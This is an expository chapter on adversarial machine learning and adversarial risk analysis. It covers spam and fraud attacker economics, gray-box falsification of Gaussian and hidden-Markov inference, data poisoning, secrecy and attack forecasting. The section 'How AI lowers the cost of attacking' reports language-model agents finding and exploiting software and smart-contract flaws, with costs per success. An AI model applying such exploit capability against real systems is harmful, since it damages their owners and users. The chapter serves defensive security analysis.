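*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was an early paper to give a classifier's attacker both gains and costs. The attacker is a spammer who earns a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and pays for each change he makes to it. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is over a threshold.

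The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than he would gain. Suppose a delivered message is worth 20 to him, and each added word costs 1 and lowers the total by half a point. If a message is 6 points over the threshold, he adds 12 words. If it is 11 points over, he would need 22 words, so he leaves it unchanged. The cost term therefore limits which disguised messages the defender has to expect.

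Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They set the value of a delivered spam message to the spammer at 20 and tried three ways of penalizing his changes. They then built a second filter that took the spammer's calculation into account. For each incoming message, it estimated how likely he was to have produced it by disguising another message. The table shows how much spam each filter missed when the defender's penalty for wrongly blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for letting spam through.

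| What the spammer can do | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add words, at 1 each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms, at 1 each | 408 | 164 |

The second filter recovered almost everything the spammer had gained by adding words. But it was given his exact gains and costs, and he chose his changes assuming that the filter was still the ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues expect that in practice each side could roughly guess the other's parameters. When they let both sides keep adapting, the game never settled. Words that had made spam look legitimate became signs of spam once the spammer used them, so he dropped them, and later they became useful again.

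In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge but kept costs, assigning each feature a cost per unit of change.

Most later research left out the attacker's costs. According to Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, this happened when researchers turned to image classifiers and began to limit how far an attacker could change an image's color values, so that a person wouldn't notice. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, finds that researchers in different fields use different cost functions largely out of convention, and he considers all the common ones highly stylized. He sees the same problem in research on strategic classification, where people change their features to get a favorable decision, as when college applicants pay for test preparation. Researchers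 there often assume linear costs because they make the mathematics easier.

A limit on visible changes makes little sense for a payment. Kireev and colleagues ask whether anyone would notice a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, and whether it would matter if they did. A thief who gets a $2,000 payment past the screen has made a very noticeable change and a good profit. They therefore go back to costs and define two kinds of attacker:

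- A *cost-bounded* attacker has the same budget for every input, and uses any alteration within that budget that changes the classifier's decision.
- A *utility-bounded* attacker subtracts the cost of the alteration from the gain, and attacks only if the difference reaches a margin that he has set.

The difference matters when some inputs are worth more than others. A cost-bounded attacker with a $30 budget would spend up to $30 to disguise a payment, whether it is worth $20 or $2,000. A utility-bounded attacker who wants at least $10 profit would spend up to $10 on the $20 payment and up to $1,990 on the $2,000 one. A defender who plans for the fixed budget will therefore underestimate how much an attacker would spend to disguise the payments that would cost her most.

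Neither attacker quite maximizes expected utility. Each can query the classifier and see its score, so he knows whether an altered input will get through before he uses it, and he accepts any attack that is good enough. Kireev and colleagues suggest that he could account for the risk of being caught by subtracting the expected loss from his gain, as in the fraud example. In preliminary tests, they also tried an attacker who maximizes profit within a fixed budget, and the results differed only marginally from those for the cost-bounded attacker.

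They tested the two attackers on about 600,000 card transactions, 300,000 home-loan applications and 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots. The gain from a fraudulent transaction was its amount. Changing the type of device cost $0.10, changing the email domain $0.20, and changing the type of card $20, roughly the price of a stolen card on US darknet markets. The attack was score-based, and at each step the attacker made the change that moved the score furthest per dollar. Against undefended classifiers, a cost-bounded attacker averaged a profit of about $10 to $125 per successful attack, depending on the classifier. He could disguise nearly all the transactions from the most vulnerable classifier, a neural network.

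The home-loan results are harder to interpret. Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, although an applicant who intends to repay some of it gains less. They find average profits of $400,000 to $600,000, while the most expensive single change with a fixed price, such as buying a fake diploma, costs $1,000, so the cost term hardly restrains the attacker.

For a defence, they used *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from inputs that have been altered to cause the largest error within some limit. They set the limit either at a fixed budget or, for the utility-bounded attacker, at the gain from each input minus his margin. They also tried ignoring every feature that an attacker can change. For the Twitter accounts, this reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so they saw no room for a better defence. Accuracy fell more for card transactions, from 75.5%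 to 68.5%, and for home loans, from 68.0% to 55.6%.

When the defender trained against a utility-bounded attacker, who wants profit, that attacker succeeded on card transactions only if he would accept a smaller profit than the defender had assumed. Training against an attacker with a fixed budget worked less well when the real attacker wanted profit. On home loans it helped little, and in one setting the attacker made more than he did against the undefended model. The opposite mistake did less damage, because models trained against a utility-bounded attacker also resisted attackers with a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend planning for the utility-bounded attacker when the defender doesn't know which kind she faces.

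This still requires the defender to estimate the attacker's gains and costs, and Kireev and colleagues based their own prices on hypothetical scenarios. She can simplify the task by using a lower bound on his costs, since a defence that holds against an attacker with low costs also holds against one with higher costs. But the bound no longer holds if his costs later drop below it.

### How AI lowers the cost of attacking

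*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula much like the thief's to attacks on software. The value of an exploit (a working way to take advantage of a flaw) is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. The paper considers only attackers who want money, and excludes states, which already have all the resources they need.

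Much of the cost of an exploit is the same however many people use the program. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software, and obscure programs have been fairly safe despite their poor security. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument and describes the flaws in such programs as a "previously uneconomical attack surface".

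Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the code and reported 54 possible flaws. The researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. Companies with millions of users pay an average reward of $501 for reports of this type of flaw, so one in an extension with a few hundred users is probably worth far less than $90. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack was not yet profitable, but would be if equally capable models became much cheaper.

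Language models have become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the task and the level. Models have also improved. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues could not get their model to turn its bug reports into working exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 known flaws in the ExploitGym test, with two hours for each.

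Several measurements now put a price on attacks by AI agents:

| Source | Task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Find and exploit unknown flaws in 2,849 smart contracts | $1,738 |
| *Mako* | Break into 104 test websites | $4.61 |
| *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, with GLM-5.2 | Exploit known flaws in ExploitGym | $53 |
| *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, with GLM-5.3 | The same | $116 |
| GPT-5.5, in the same comparison | The same | $239 |

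The low figures come from tests in which every target has a flaw. *Mako* (2026) describes an agent that attacks websites built for practice, and *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a team of agents that start from a known flaw. A real attacker also has to pay to search targets that have no flaw.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues included that cost. In October 2025 they ran an agent based on GPT-5 on recently deployed smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, using a simulator so that nobody lost money. Each run cost $1.22, but only two of the 2,849 contracts yielded an exploit, so each success cost $1,738. The average exploit brought in $1,847, leaving a profit of $109. An attacker who doesn't yet know which contracts have flaws can therefore expect about $1.30 from a run that costs $1.22. With a margin that thin, a small fall in cost makes a large difference. If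 the runs cost half as much, the profit per exploit would be $978, about nine times as much. Two successes are too few for a reliable estimate, but one of the flaws was clearly worth exploiting, since a real attacker used it to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

The *DoGNAVY-Exploit* results are also relevant to who can attack. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company can cut off a customer who misuses them. With GLM-5.3, the system exploited 157 flaws in a slightly smaller version of the test, as many as Mythos Preview had in May.

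AI can also raise the gain from an attack. Carlini and colleagues expect criminals to have a model read each victim's files and set the ransom to match, instead of making everyone the same kind of demand as they do now. Xiao and colleagues found that when two models exploited the same flaw in a contract in simulation, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking every pool of money that the flaw exposed.

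In the fraud example, cheaper labor matters most for small purchases. Suppose each attempt takes $160 of labor, perhaps to research the cardholder and imitate his habits. A small purchase under the strict rule is then worth $150 − $160 = −$10, so the thief stays away. If an AI agent does the same work for $5, the purchase is worth $145, so he attacks. A large purchase under the lax rule pays in either case.

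Deterring him also becomes harder. When the work cost $160, the bank could keep him away by blocking just over 8% of small purchases. At $5 it would have to block more than 39%, which few honest customers would tolerate. If it kept blocking 10%, his loss when blocked would have to exceed $1,750, up from $200. AI doesn't reduce that loss, since a blocked thief still needs a new card and a new account. The bank might therefore do better to make accounts expensive to replace than to rely on the labor fraud takes. It should also recalculate whether the attacks it has left out of its plans as unprofitable would pay at a tenth of today's labor cost.

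## How uncertainty about the target changes the attack

The thief in the fraud example has so far known which rule the bank uses. Suppose now that he doesn't, and let q be the probability he assigns to the rule being strict. As in the general gray-box calculation, he averages the value of each purchase over the two rules. The large purchase is worth −185q + 1,080(1 − q) = 1,080 − 1,265q to him, and the small one is worth 150q + 175(1 − q) = 175 − 25q. He prefers the large purchase whenever q is below 905/1,240, or about 0.73.

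A thief who thinks the two rules equally likely therefore tries the large purchase, which he expects to earn him $447.50, compared with $162.50 for the small one. If the rule is strict, the large purchase loses him $185 on average. He has reasoned correctly from what he knows, but a strict bank that assumes he knows its rule will expect small purchases and see large ones. He needs to be nearly three-quarters sure the rule is strict before the small purchase becomes his better choice, because wrongly choosing it at a lax bank leaves him $905 worse off on average, compared with $335 for wrongly choosing the large one at a strict bank.

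Some uncertainty makes no difference to the thief. Suppose he knows that the rule is lax but not how often it blocks large purchases, and he thinks 20% and 60% are equally likely. The average, 40%, is the true figure, so he values the large purchase at $1,080, as an informed thief would. His overestimates and underestimates cancel because the value of a purchase changes in proportion to the probability of a block, but in attacks on statistical models such errors often don't cancel.

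### Beliefs that are right on average

In *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians*, Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who falsifies evidence. The defender observes some quantities and infers others using a multivariate Gaussian model, which gives each quantity a bell curve and specifies how the quantities vary together. The attacker intercepts the true evidence and passes on a version altered within limits.

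The attacker has two objectives. One is disruption, or moving the defender's conclusions as far as he can. Caballero and colleagues measure this by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the defender is inferring a single quantity with this model, the divergence is ½(s/σ)², where s is the shift in her estimate and σ is the standard deviation expressing her remaining uncertainty. The other objective is plausibility. Evidence that would be very unusual under her model may arouse suspicion, so the attacker subtracts a penalty that grows as the evidence gets less typical.

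The white-box attacker knows the model's means and covariances, and picks the evidence z that maximizes

w₁ × disruption(z) + w₂ × plausibility(z).

The weights express how much he cares about each objective, after a rescaling that makes the two comparable. The gray-box attacker has a probability distribution over the means and covariances, so he maximizes the expected value of the same sum. In practice, he draws many models from this distribution, averages the sum over them, and looks for the evidence with the highest average.

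A gray-box attacker whose beliefs are right on average may still not choose the white-box attack, because the penalty depends on the inverse of the variance. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the attacker thinks 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, so his average is correct. For evidence 2 units from the typical value, the penalty is proportional to 2² divided by the variance, which is 4 at the true variance. The attacker's two possible variances give 8 and 2.67, so he expects an average of 5.33 and overestimates the penalty by a third.

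If the attacker overestimated both objectives by the same factor, rescaling would remove the error. Caballero and colleagues derive the expected penalty and disruption for a standard family of beliefs and find that they can differ from the true values. With the beliefs in their first experiment, the expected penalty is 13 times its true value, and the expected disruption is 13 times its true value plus a term reflecting the attacker's uncertainty about how the known quantities relate to the unknown ones. Rescaling removes the factor of 13 but leaves the extra term, so the uncertain attacker and a fully informed one maximize different functions. How much this matters depends on the problem.

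### House prices and loan rates

The first experiment uses home values in Arizona. In January 2000, Zillow's index covered 11 of the state's 15 counties, and the defender infers values for the other four, perhaps to assess taxes. The attacker may change each of the 11 known values by up to $15,000 and weights disruption and plausibility equally. The white-box attack produced a divergence of 255.3. With a single unknown county, that would be an error of more than 22 standard deviations. The estimate for Apache County fell from $109,000 to $77,000, and Cochise County's rose from $45,000 to $75,000.

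A gray-box attacker whose beliefs were right on average did just as well as the white-box attacker. Using 10,000 sampled models, he reached a divergence of 256.8. This is slightly above the white-box figure because the white-box attacker gave up a little disruption for plausibility. The two attacks were nearly identical, with both moving the same eight values in the same directions as far as the limit allowed, so the modest difference in what the attackers were maximizing had little effect. Random noise within the same limits reached a divergence of only 109.0.

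Caballero and colleagues then changed the attacker's beliefs.

| What the attacker believes, on average | Divergence |
|---|---|
| The truth | 256.8 |
| The truth, with more confidence | 257.6 |
| Correct average prices, but counties vary more independently | 58.4 |
| Average prices half as high, covariances a quarter as large | 309.9 |
| Average prices twice as high, covariances a tenth as large | 38.5 |

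Inaccurate beliefs lead to an inaccurate attack, but not always a weaker one. Two of the misinformed attackers did less damage than random noise. However, the attacker who thought prices were half as high as they were disrupted the defender's conclusions more than the white-box attacker did, presumably because he misjudged what would look plausible. A larger disruption is bad for the attacker if the defender notices it, but it does her more harm if she misses it.

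In the second experiment, the defender estimates the interest rate on a loan from seven facts about the borrower, and the attacker may change each by up to 10%. With the true facts, her estimate was 12.7%. The white-box attack lowered it to 12.1%. The gray-box attack, with 10,000 samples, lowered it only to 12.5%, although the attacker's beliefs about her model again centered on the truth. The two attacks differed in how they changed only two of the seven facts.

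The gray-box attacker did badly because he was so unsure of the regression coefficients, which give the effect of each fact on the rate. With the beliefs in this experiment, the disruption he expects is the square of the shift that the true coefficients would produce, plus half the sum of the squared changes. The second term counts changes in any direction, because he thinks that any fact might have a large effect. For the changes in the white-box attack, the first term is about 0.4 and the second is about 115. He therefore expects almost any large change to move the estimate, and has little reason to choose changes that all push it the same way.

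The gray-box attacker's choice also changed with the number of samples. With 2,500 samples he raised one of the facts by 10%, and with 10,000 he lowered it by 10%. The divergence ranged from 0.000009 to 0.0007 across sample sizes, compared with 0.007 for the white-box attack. The 12.5% estimate therefore comes from a calculation that had not converged, though every version of the gray-box attack was far weaker than the white-box one.

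Random noise moved the loan estimate more than any of the gray-box attacks, with a divergence of 0.0047, or roughly half a percentage point. This was a single draw, so the result may be partly luck. Noise is also added without regard to plausibility. Here it raised the borrower's income while lowering the credit limit, although the attacker wants facts that fit together. Caballero and colleagues report that noise scored worse than the gray-box attack on the attacker's objective for this reason. But they scored the noise under the true model and the gray-box attack under the attacker's beliefs, so those two scores aren't directly comparable. The noise can be compared with the white-box attack, which scored −0.004 to the noise's −0.011.

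In a third experiment, the defender tracked a moving object from noisy readings of its position. Depending on the limits and weights, the white-box attacker mostly falsified either the object's course or its speed. The gray-box attacker shifted the readings further north and less far east at every setting, even though his beliefs were right on average. Partial knowledge can thus change the kind of attack as well as its strength.

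### Averaging over candidate models

The attackers in these experiments know that the model is Gaussian and lack only its parameters. An attacker may also be unsure what type of model he faces. Arce and colleagues handle this with the weighted list of candidate models described earlier. To build an attack, the attacker draws models from the list in proportion to their weights and uses them to estimate how a small change to the input would move the averaged prediction. He makes the change that brings the prediction closer to his target, then repeats. If he can see some of the real system's outputs, he raises the weights of the candidates that predicted them well. The list can be infinite, for instance when a parameter could take any value in a range.

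An attacker who expects to learn in this way may choose his first attack partly for what he will learn from it. Suppose the thief puts the probability of the strict rule at 0.8. For a single purchase, he prefers a small one, which is worth $155 to him, to a large one, which is worth $68. Now suppose he has two stolen cards. He would learn almost nothing from a small purchase, because it nearly always goes through under either rule, so he would choose a small purchase again. The two together are worth $310.

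If he starts with a large purchase, it goes through with probability 0.16. If it does, his probability for the strict rule drops to 0.25, and a second large purchase is worth about $764. If the bank blocks the first one, he makes a small purchase worth about $152. This plan is worth $68 + 0.16 × $764 + 0.84 × $152, or about $318, so he should start with the large purchase. A bank that forecasts each purchase separately would mispredict his first purchase.

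Arce and colleagues' own tests are simpler, because their attacker works from one substitute model instead of a weighted list. In one test, a winery reports 11 measurements of a wine to a rating agency, which values the wine with a neural network. The winery falsifies the measurements slightly to raise the valuation from about 1.4 to a target of 3. Without knowing the network's architecture, the winery did almost as well as with full knowledge, and hit the target at the largest falsification tested. It missed by 0.73 with a third of the training data, by 0.43 when it knew only the seven most informative measurements, and by 1.36 when it knew only the seven least informative. Arce and colleagues consider even the last attack reasonably effective, which seems generous, since honest reporting would have missed by about 1.6.

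In another test, the attacker had neither the defender's training data nor her prior beliefs, and used different data from the same source. He could still shift a regression model's average prediction, but with larger changes he did so less well than a white-box attacker. When he tried to make the predictions more uncertain without changing their average, he failed at every attack strength tested. This type of model's predictions are most uncertain for inputs far from its training data, so an attacker with other data probably can't tell where those inputs are.

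### Attacks that may not take effect

So far the attacker has controlled what the defender sees. *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data* (Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states nobody can observe directly, such as the positions of a target, and produces an observation in each one. The defender infers the states from the observations. The attacker tries to replace some of the observations, but each attempt has some probability of failing and leaving the true observation in place. Each attempt also costs him money or risks discovery.

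The attacker knows that the defender uses a hidden Markov model, and he knows its possible states and observations. He doesn't know the probabilities of moving between states or of seeing each observation, so he has a distribution over them. The argument for this division is that an attacker can find out fairly easily what type of algorithm an organization uses, but has much more trouble finding its exact parameters. He maximizes his expected utility over both his uncertainty about the model and the possible failures. He may want to hide his true position at a certain time, make the defender believe a false one, or suggest an entire false route.

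The chance of failure can change which attack the attacker chooses, because attacks that need several steps to succeed lose the most value when the steps are unreliable. Suppose that replacing two observations would add 10 to his utility, but only if both replacements succeed, while replacing a different observation would add 5 by itself. Each attempt lowers his utility by 1. If every attempt succeeded, he would choose the pair, for a net gain of 8 rather than 4. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.6, the expected net gain is 0.36 × 10 − 2 = 1.6 for the pair and 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 for the single replacement, so he chooses the single replacement.

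One limitation is that the defender in this study takes no precautions. Her attacker therefore has no reason to wonder whether she expects him.

Much of the related research still assumes that the attacker has full knowledge. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) leaves limited knowledge to future work. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) uses a white-box setting as the benchmark for how vulnerable a defender is to an informed attacker. That attacker knows the data and the model, and when he wants to change a decision, he also knows how the defender values its outcomes.

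One of their examples suggests how much the attacker relies on that last item. A regulator has measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from 919 homes in Minnesota, and must decide whether to order work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs $2,000, and she expects the radon to do $2,188 worth of harm, so she orders it. The attacker deletes seven homes from the data, all in other counties, which lowers her estimate to $1,976, so she doesn't order the work.

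The attack works with only $24 to spare. If the regulator had put the cost of the work at $1,970, the same deletions would have failed. An attacker who didn't know her figure would have to consider a range of possible costs. He might delete more homes to be safe, which would make the tampering easier to notice, or decide that the attack wasn't worth trying.

### When secrecy protects the defender

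An attacker often does worse when he knows less, so secrecy may be a useful defence. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues suggest this for a model's parameters. The fraud example shows what determines whether secrecy helps. The table gives the bank's average loss per attempted purchase, counting losses only from purchases that get through.

| Rule in use | Thief knows the rule | Secret rule, q below 0.73 | Secret rule, q above 0.73 |
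|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $180 (small purchase) | $100 (large purchase) | $180 (small purchase) |
| Lax | $1,200 (large purchase) | $1,200 (large purchase) | $190 (small purchase) |

Secrecy helps the bank only when the thief guesses wrong. A lax bank saves over $1,000 per attempt if the thief thinks it is probably strict, and nothing if he thinks it is probably lax. A strict bank saves $80 if he wrongly thinks it is lax enough to try a large purchase. Secrecy never harms the bank in this table. Most of the thief's gain is the bank's loss, so an attack that is worse for him is better for the bank.

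That changes if the bank has costs that the thief doesn't care about. Suppose each blocked purchase costs the bank $200, because it has to call the cardholder and issue a new card. A strict bank then loses $200 per attempt on small purchases and $290 on large ones. If it keeps its rule secret, the thief may switch from small purchases to large ones, leaving both sides worse off.

Secrecy can also undo deterrence. If a blocked purchase cost the thief $2,000 instead of $300, even a small purchase would lose him $20 on average under the strict rule, so he would leave a bank alone if he knew it was strict. If he thinks the two rules equally likely, a small purchase is worth $35 to him, so he tries it and the bank loses $180. The strict bank should therefore announce its rule, provided thieves will believe it. A lax bank would like to make the same claim, so thieves may want evidence, such as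 reports from others whose purchases the bank has blocked. If strict banks announce their rules convincingly, thieves can infer that a bank that says nothing is probably lax.

The experiments fit this account. Hiding the parameters did not help the defender who inferred house prices, because an attacker with roughly correct beliefs had nearly the same best attack as one who knew everything. It helped the lender more, whose estimate moved by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.6. In the wine test, hiding the most informative measurements helped the defender, but hiding the architecture did not. A defender who finds that a secret would change the attack should also check whether the new attack would be worse for her. Spreading false information is riskier than keeping quiet. In the house-price experiment, wrong beliefs lowered the divergence to 38.5 in one case and raised it to 309.9 in another,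 and the defender might not know in advance which to expect.

A secret that changes the attack is worth money to the attacker, as in the earlier example of the bank's records. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues note that their loan attacker would benefit from finding an insider at the lender. For a thief with one card who thinks the two rules equally likely, learning the rule first would raise his expected profit from $447.50 to $615. The information is worth the most, about $244, when q is near 0.73 and he is almost indifferent between the two purchases. A thief with many cards would pay less per card, because his own purchases soon reveal the rule. If he started at even odds and the bank blocked his first five large purchases, he would then be about 99% sure that the strict rule was in use.

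## Forecasting attacks and building a defence on the forecast

A bank that keeps its rule secret doesn't know q, the probability the thief assigns to the rule being strict, but it can still forecast what he will do. He prefers the large purchase whenever q is below about 0.73. If the bank considers every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely, it forecasts a large purchase with 73% probability and a small one with 27%. These percentages reflect only the bank's uncertainty about the thief, since he doesn't choose at random.

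Adversarial risk analysis applies the same idea to everything the defender doesn't know about the attacker. She describes her uncertainty about his utilities and beliefs with probability distributions, and then makes a forecast for a defence d as follows:

1. Draw one set of utilities and one set of beliefs from the distributions.
2. Calculate the expected utility of every attack for an attacker with those utilities and beliefs.
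3. Note which attack is best for him.
4. Repeat these steps many times.
5. Take the share of draws in which an attack came out best as its probability.

In symbols, p_D(a | d) is the probability that attack a maximizes Ψ_A(d, a), where the capital Ψ marks the attacker's expected utility as uncertain to the defender. In the gray-box version of Rios Insua and colleagues, the beliefs she draws include his beliefs about her private information, p_A(v | d). She makes a separate forecast for each defence that he would be able to see, and picks the defence with the highest expected utility to her,

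ψ_D(d) = Σ ψ_D(d, a) × p_D(a | d),

where the sum runs over the attacks and ψ_D(d, a) is her expected utility from defence d against attack a.

Suppose the bank is also unsure what the thief loses when it blocks him, and thinks $300, $1,000 and $3,000 equally likely. Four draws might look like this:

| q | Loss if blocked | Value of large purchase | Value of small purchase | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
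| 0.20 | $300 | $827 | $170 | Large |
| 0.60 | $1,000 | −$190 | $104 | Small |
| 0.50 | $3,000 | −$1,375 | −$40 | None |
| 0.85 | $300 | $5 | $154 | Small |

Over many draws, the forecast settles at 38% for a large purchase, 37% for a small one and 25% for no attack. With 1,000 draws, the typical sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the bank's judgments.

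If the bank used the average loss, $1,433, in every draw, it would forecast 28% large purchases, 72% small purchases and no deterred thieves, because a thief who loses $1,433 when blocked always finds one of the purchases worth trying. Only thieves with an unusually high loss stay away, and averaging removes them from the forecast.

The next table shows what the forecasts mean for the bank's choice of rule. It gives the bank's average fraud loss per thief who considers an attack.

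| What the bank assumes about the thief | Forecast | Loss, strict rule | Loss, lax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule, loses $300 if blocked | Small if strict, large if lax | $180 | $1,200 |
| Doesn't know the rule, loses $300 | 73% large, 27% small | $122 | $927 |
| Doesn't know the rule, loses $300, $1,000 or $3,000 | 38% large, 37% small, 25% none | $104 | $528 |

The bank would adopt the strict rule in every case if it didn't also block more honest customers. If blocking these extra customers costs the bank $600 for each thief who considers an attack, the strict rule is worth adopting under the assumptions in the top two rows, where it saves $1,020 and $805, but not under those in the bottom row, where it saves $423.

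### Where the distributions come from

An attacker won't tell the defender his utilities, so the defender has to estimate them mostly by judgment. Naveiro and colleagues choose families of distributions that require only a best guess and a margin of error. They use a gamma distribution for the attacker's gain, a beta distribution for his probability that an attack will fail, and a simple range for his costs and his taste for risk.

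*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) works through a case based on a Spanish document-management firm, with disguised data. The firm's only competitor is considering a denial-of-service attack, which would flood the firm's website with traffic until customers can't use it. The competitor can attack up to 30 times. It would gain whatever business the firm lost, up to €1.5 million, less the cost of the attack and of any punishment. Experts put its chance of being caught at 0.2%.

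The firm first estimates that an average attack lasts four hours and that it would lose all its business after five to eight days offline. It then assumes that the competitor's estimates are similar but not identical. For example, he may estimate the average length of an attack at anywhere from about three to six hours. The firm simulates his decision for each of 40 combinations of security measures, because he can find out which measures it has by scanning its network.

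By the firm's figures, a four-hour outage is worth between €31,250 and €50,000 to the competitor. If the firm pays €4,800 a year for a service that absorbs up to 10 gigabits of hostile traffic per second, only about 3% of attacks would be strong enough to get through. The expected gain from one attack would fall to between about €900 and €1,500, which might not cover the competitor's costs. The service therefore changes the probability of an attack as well as the damage from one. A forecast based only on how often similar firms were attacked last year would not account for this.

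Centering the distribution of the attacker's possible beliefs on the defender's own is convenient, but it assumes that the attacker makes no large systematic mistakes. The attacker in the house-price experiment who thought prices were half their true level would have been far outside such a distribution. Widening the distribution helps only if it then includes what the attacker really believes. Records of past attacks can sometimes show that the center is wrong.

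The defender may also doubt that the attacker maximizes expected utility at all. Banks and colleagues suggest giving a probability to each way he might decide, forecasting the attack under each, and averaging the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. If the bank thinks 20% of thieves simply repeat the large purchase that worked last month and the rest are like the thief who loses $300, its forecast for large purchases rises from 73% to 78%.

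### Equilibria and Bayesian games

Game theorists usually assume common knowledge. If the defender knows the attacker's utilities and beliefs, and he sees her defence before choosing his attack, she can work out his best response to each defence and pick the defence whose response suits her best. She then forecasts a single attack with probability 1.

If neither side sees the other's choice, the standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. With the $600 cost for honest customers and a thief who loses $300 when blocked, the fraud example has no equilibrium in which both sides choose with certainty. If the bank uses the strict rule, the thief makes small purchases, but the bank would then prefer the lax rule. The thief would respond with large purchases, and the bank would return to the strict rule. In the only equilibrium,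 both sides randomize. The bank uses the strict rule with probability 0.73, which makes the two purchases equally good for the thief. The thief makes large purchases with probability 0.54, which makes the two rules equally expensive for the bank.

The 54% depends only on the bank's costs, including the $600 for honest customers. To randomize this way, the thief would have to know what annoyed customers cost the bank, and it is hard to see how he would. A bank using adversarial risk analysis doesn't have to assume he knows. With the 73% forecast, its expected cost is $722 under the strict rule and $927 under the lax one, so it always uses the strict rule.

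However, the equilibrium strategy costs the bank $737 whatever the thieves do. If they learn that the bank always uses the strict rule, they will switch to small purchases, and the bank's cost will rise to $780. A defender who expects attackers to work out her choice should therefore be wary of a plan that is best only against her current forecast.

In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi weakened the assumption of common knowledge by introducing *Bayesian games*. Each player has a type, known only to that player, that determines the player's utilities and beliefs. All players start with the same probabilities for the types, called the *common prior*, and everybody knows this. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type of every player chooses a best response to the other players' strategies.

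Banks and colleagues prove that a Bayesian game and adversarial risk analysis recommend the same defence when the attacker sees the defence before he chooses. The proof treats each draw of the attacker's utilities and beliefs as a type, and the defender's distribution over the draws as the prior, so both methods average the defender's expected utility over the same attacker responses. In this case, adversarial risk analysis is mainly a practical way to specify the types and their probabilities, which the theory of Bayesian games does not supply.

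The two methods can disagree when the players choose at the same time, because the thief's q in a Bayesian game must follow from the common prior and the bank's equilibrium strategy, whereas in adversarial risk analysis the bank can judge that thieves are badly informed. In *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025) object to common priors in security for the same reasons they object to common knowledge.

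Banks and colleagues concede that none of their objections to game theory is decisive. Harsanyi criticized the Bayesian approach that adversarial risk analysis builds on. The two sides disagree about what should constrain a forecast. An equilibrium bases the forecast on what a well-informed opponent would do, even if the real opponent isn't well informed. Adversarial risk analysis leaves the forecast to the defender's judgment, so a careless defender can justify almost any plan.

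If the defender's forecast gives every attack some probability, she is guaranteed never to choose a defence when another does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one, because the other defence would have a higher average. This is a reason to avoid forecasts of exactly zero. Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one to the number of times each attack came out best in the simulation, so that an attack that never did keeps a small probability.

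### Beliefs about beliefs

The distribution for q is the hardest part of the bank's forecast to justify, because it leads to the regress mentioned earlier, in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning. *Level-k* models divide this regress into steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, and each higher-level player assumes the opponent is one level below. The table applies these levels to the fraud example, again with the $600 cost for honest customers and a $300 loss for a blocked thief.

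| Level | Player | Expects | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bank | Nothing in particular | Either rule, at even odds |
| 1 | Thief | Either rule, at even odds | Large purchase |
| 2 | Bank | Large purchase | Strict rule |
| 3 | Thief | Strict rule | Small purchase |
| 4 | Bank | Small purchase | Lax rule |
| 5 | Thief | Lax rule | Large purchase |

As the bank adds levels, the thief's choice keeps alternating between large and small, so the forecast never settles and depends on the level at which the bank stops.

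In other situations the levels cause less trouble. Banks and colleagues return to Daphne and Apollo, the bidders for a rare book. Daphne believes that Apollo expects her to bid a random fraction of what the book is worth to her, usually close to the full amount. His best response is to bid 90% of what it is worth to him. She thinks it is worth between $140 and $200 to him, most likely about $170, so she expects a bid between $126 and $180. If the book is worth $175 to her, her expected profit is highest at a bid of about $156. (Banks and colleagues give $161.67, but that doesn't maximize the profit they define.)

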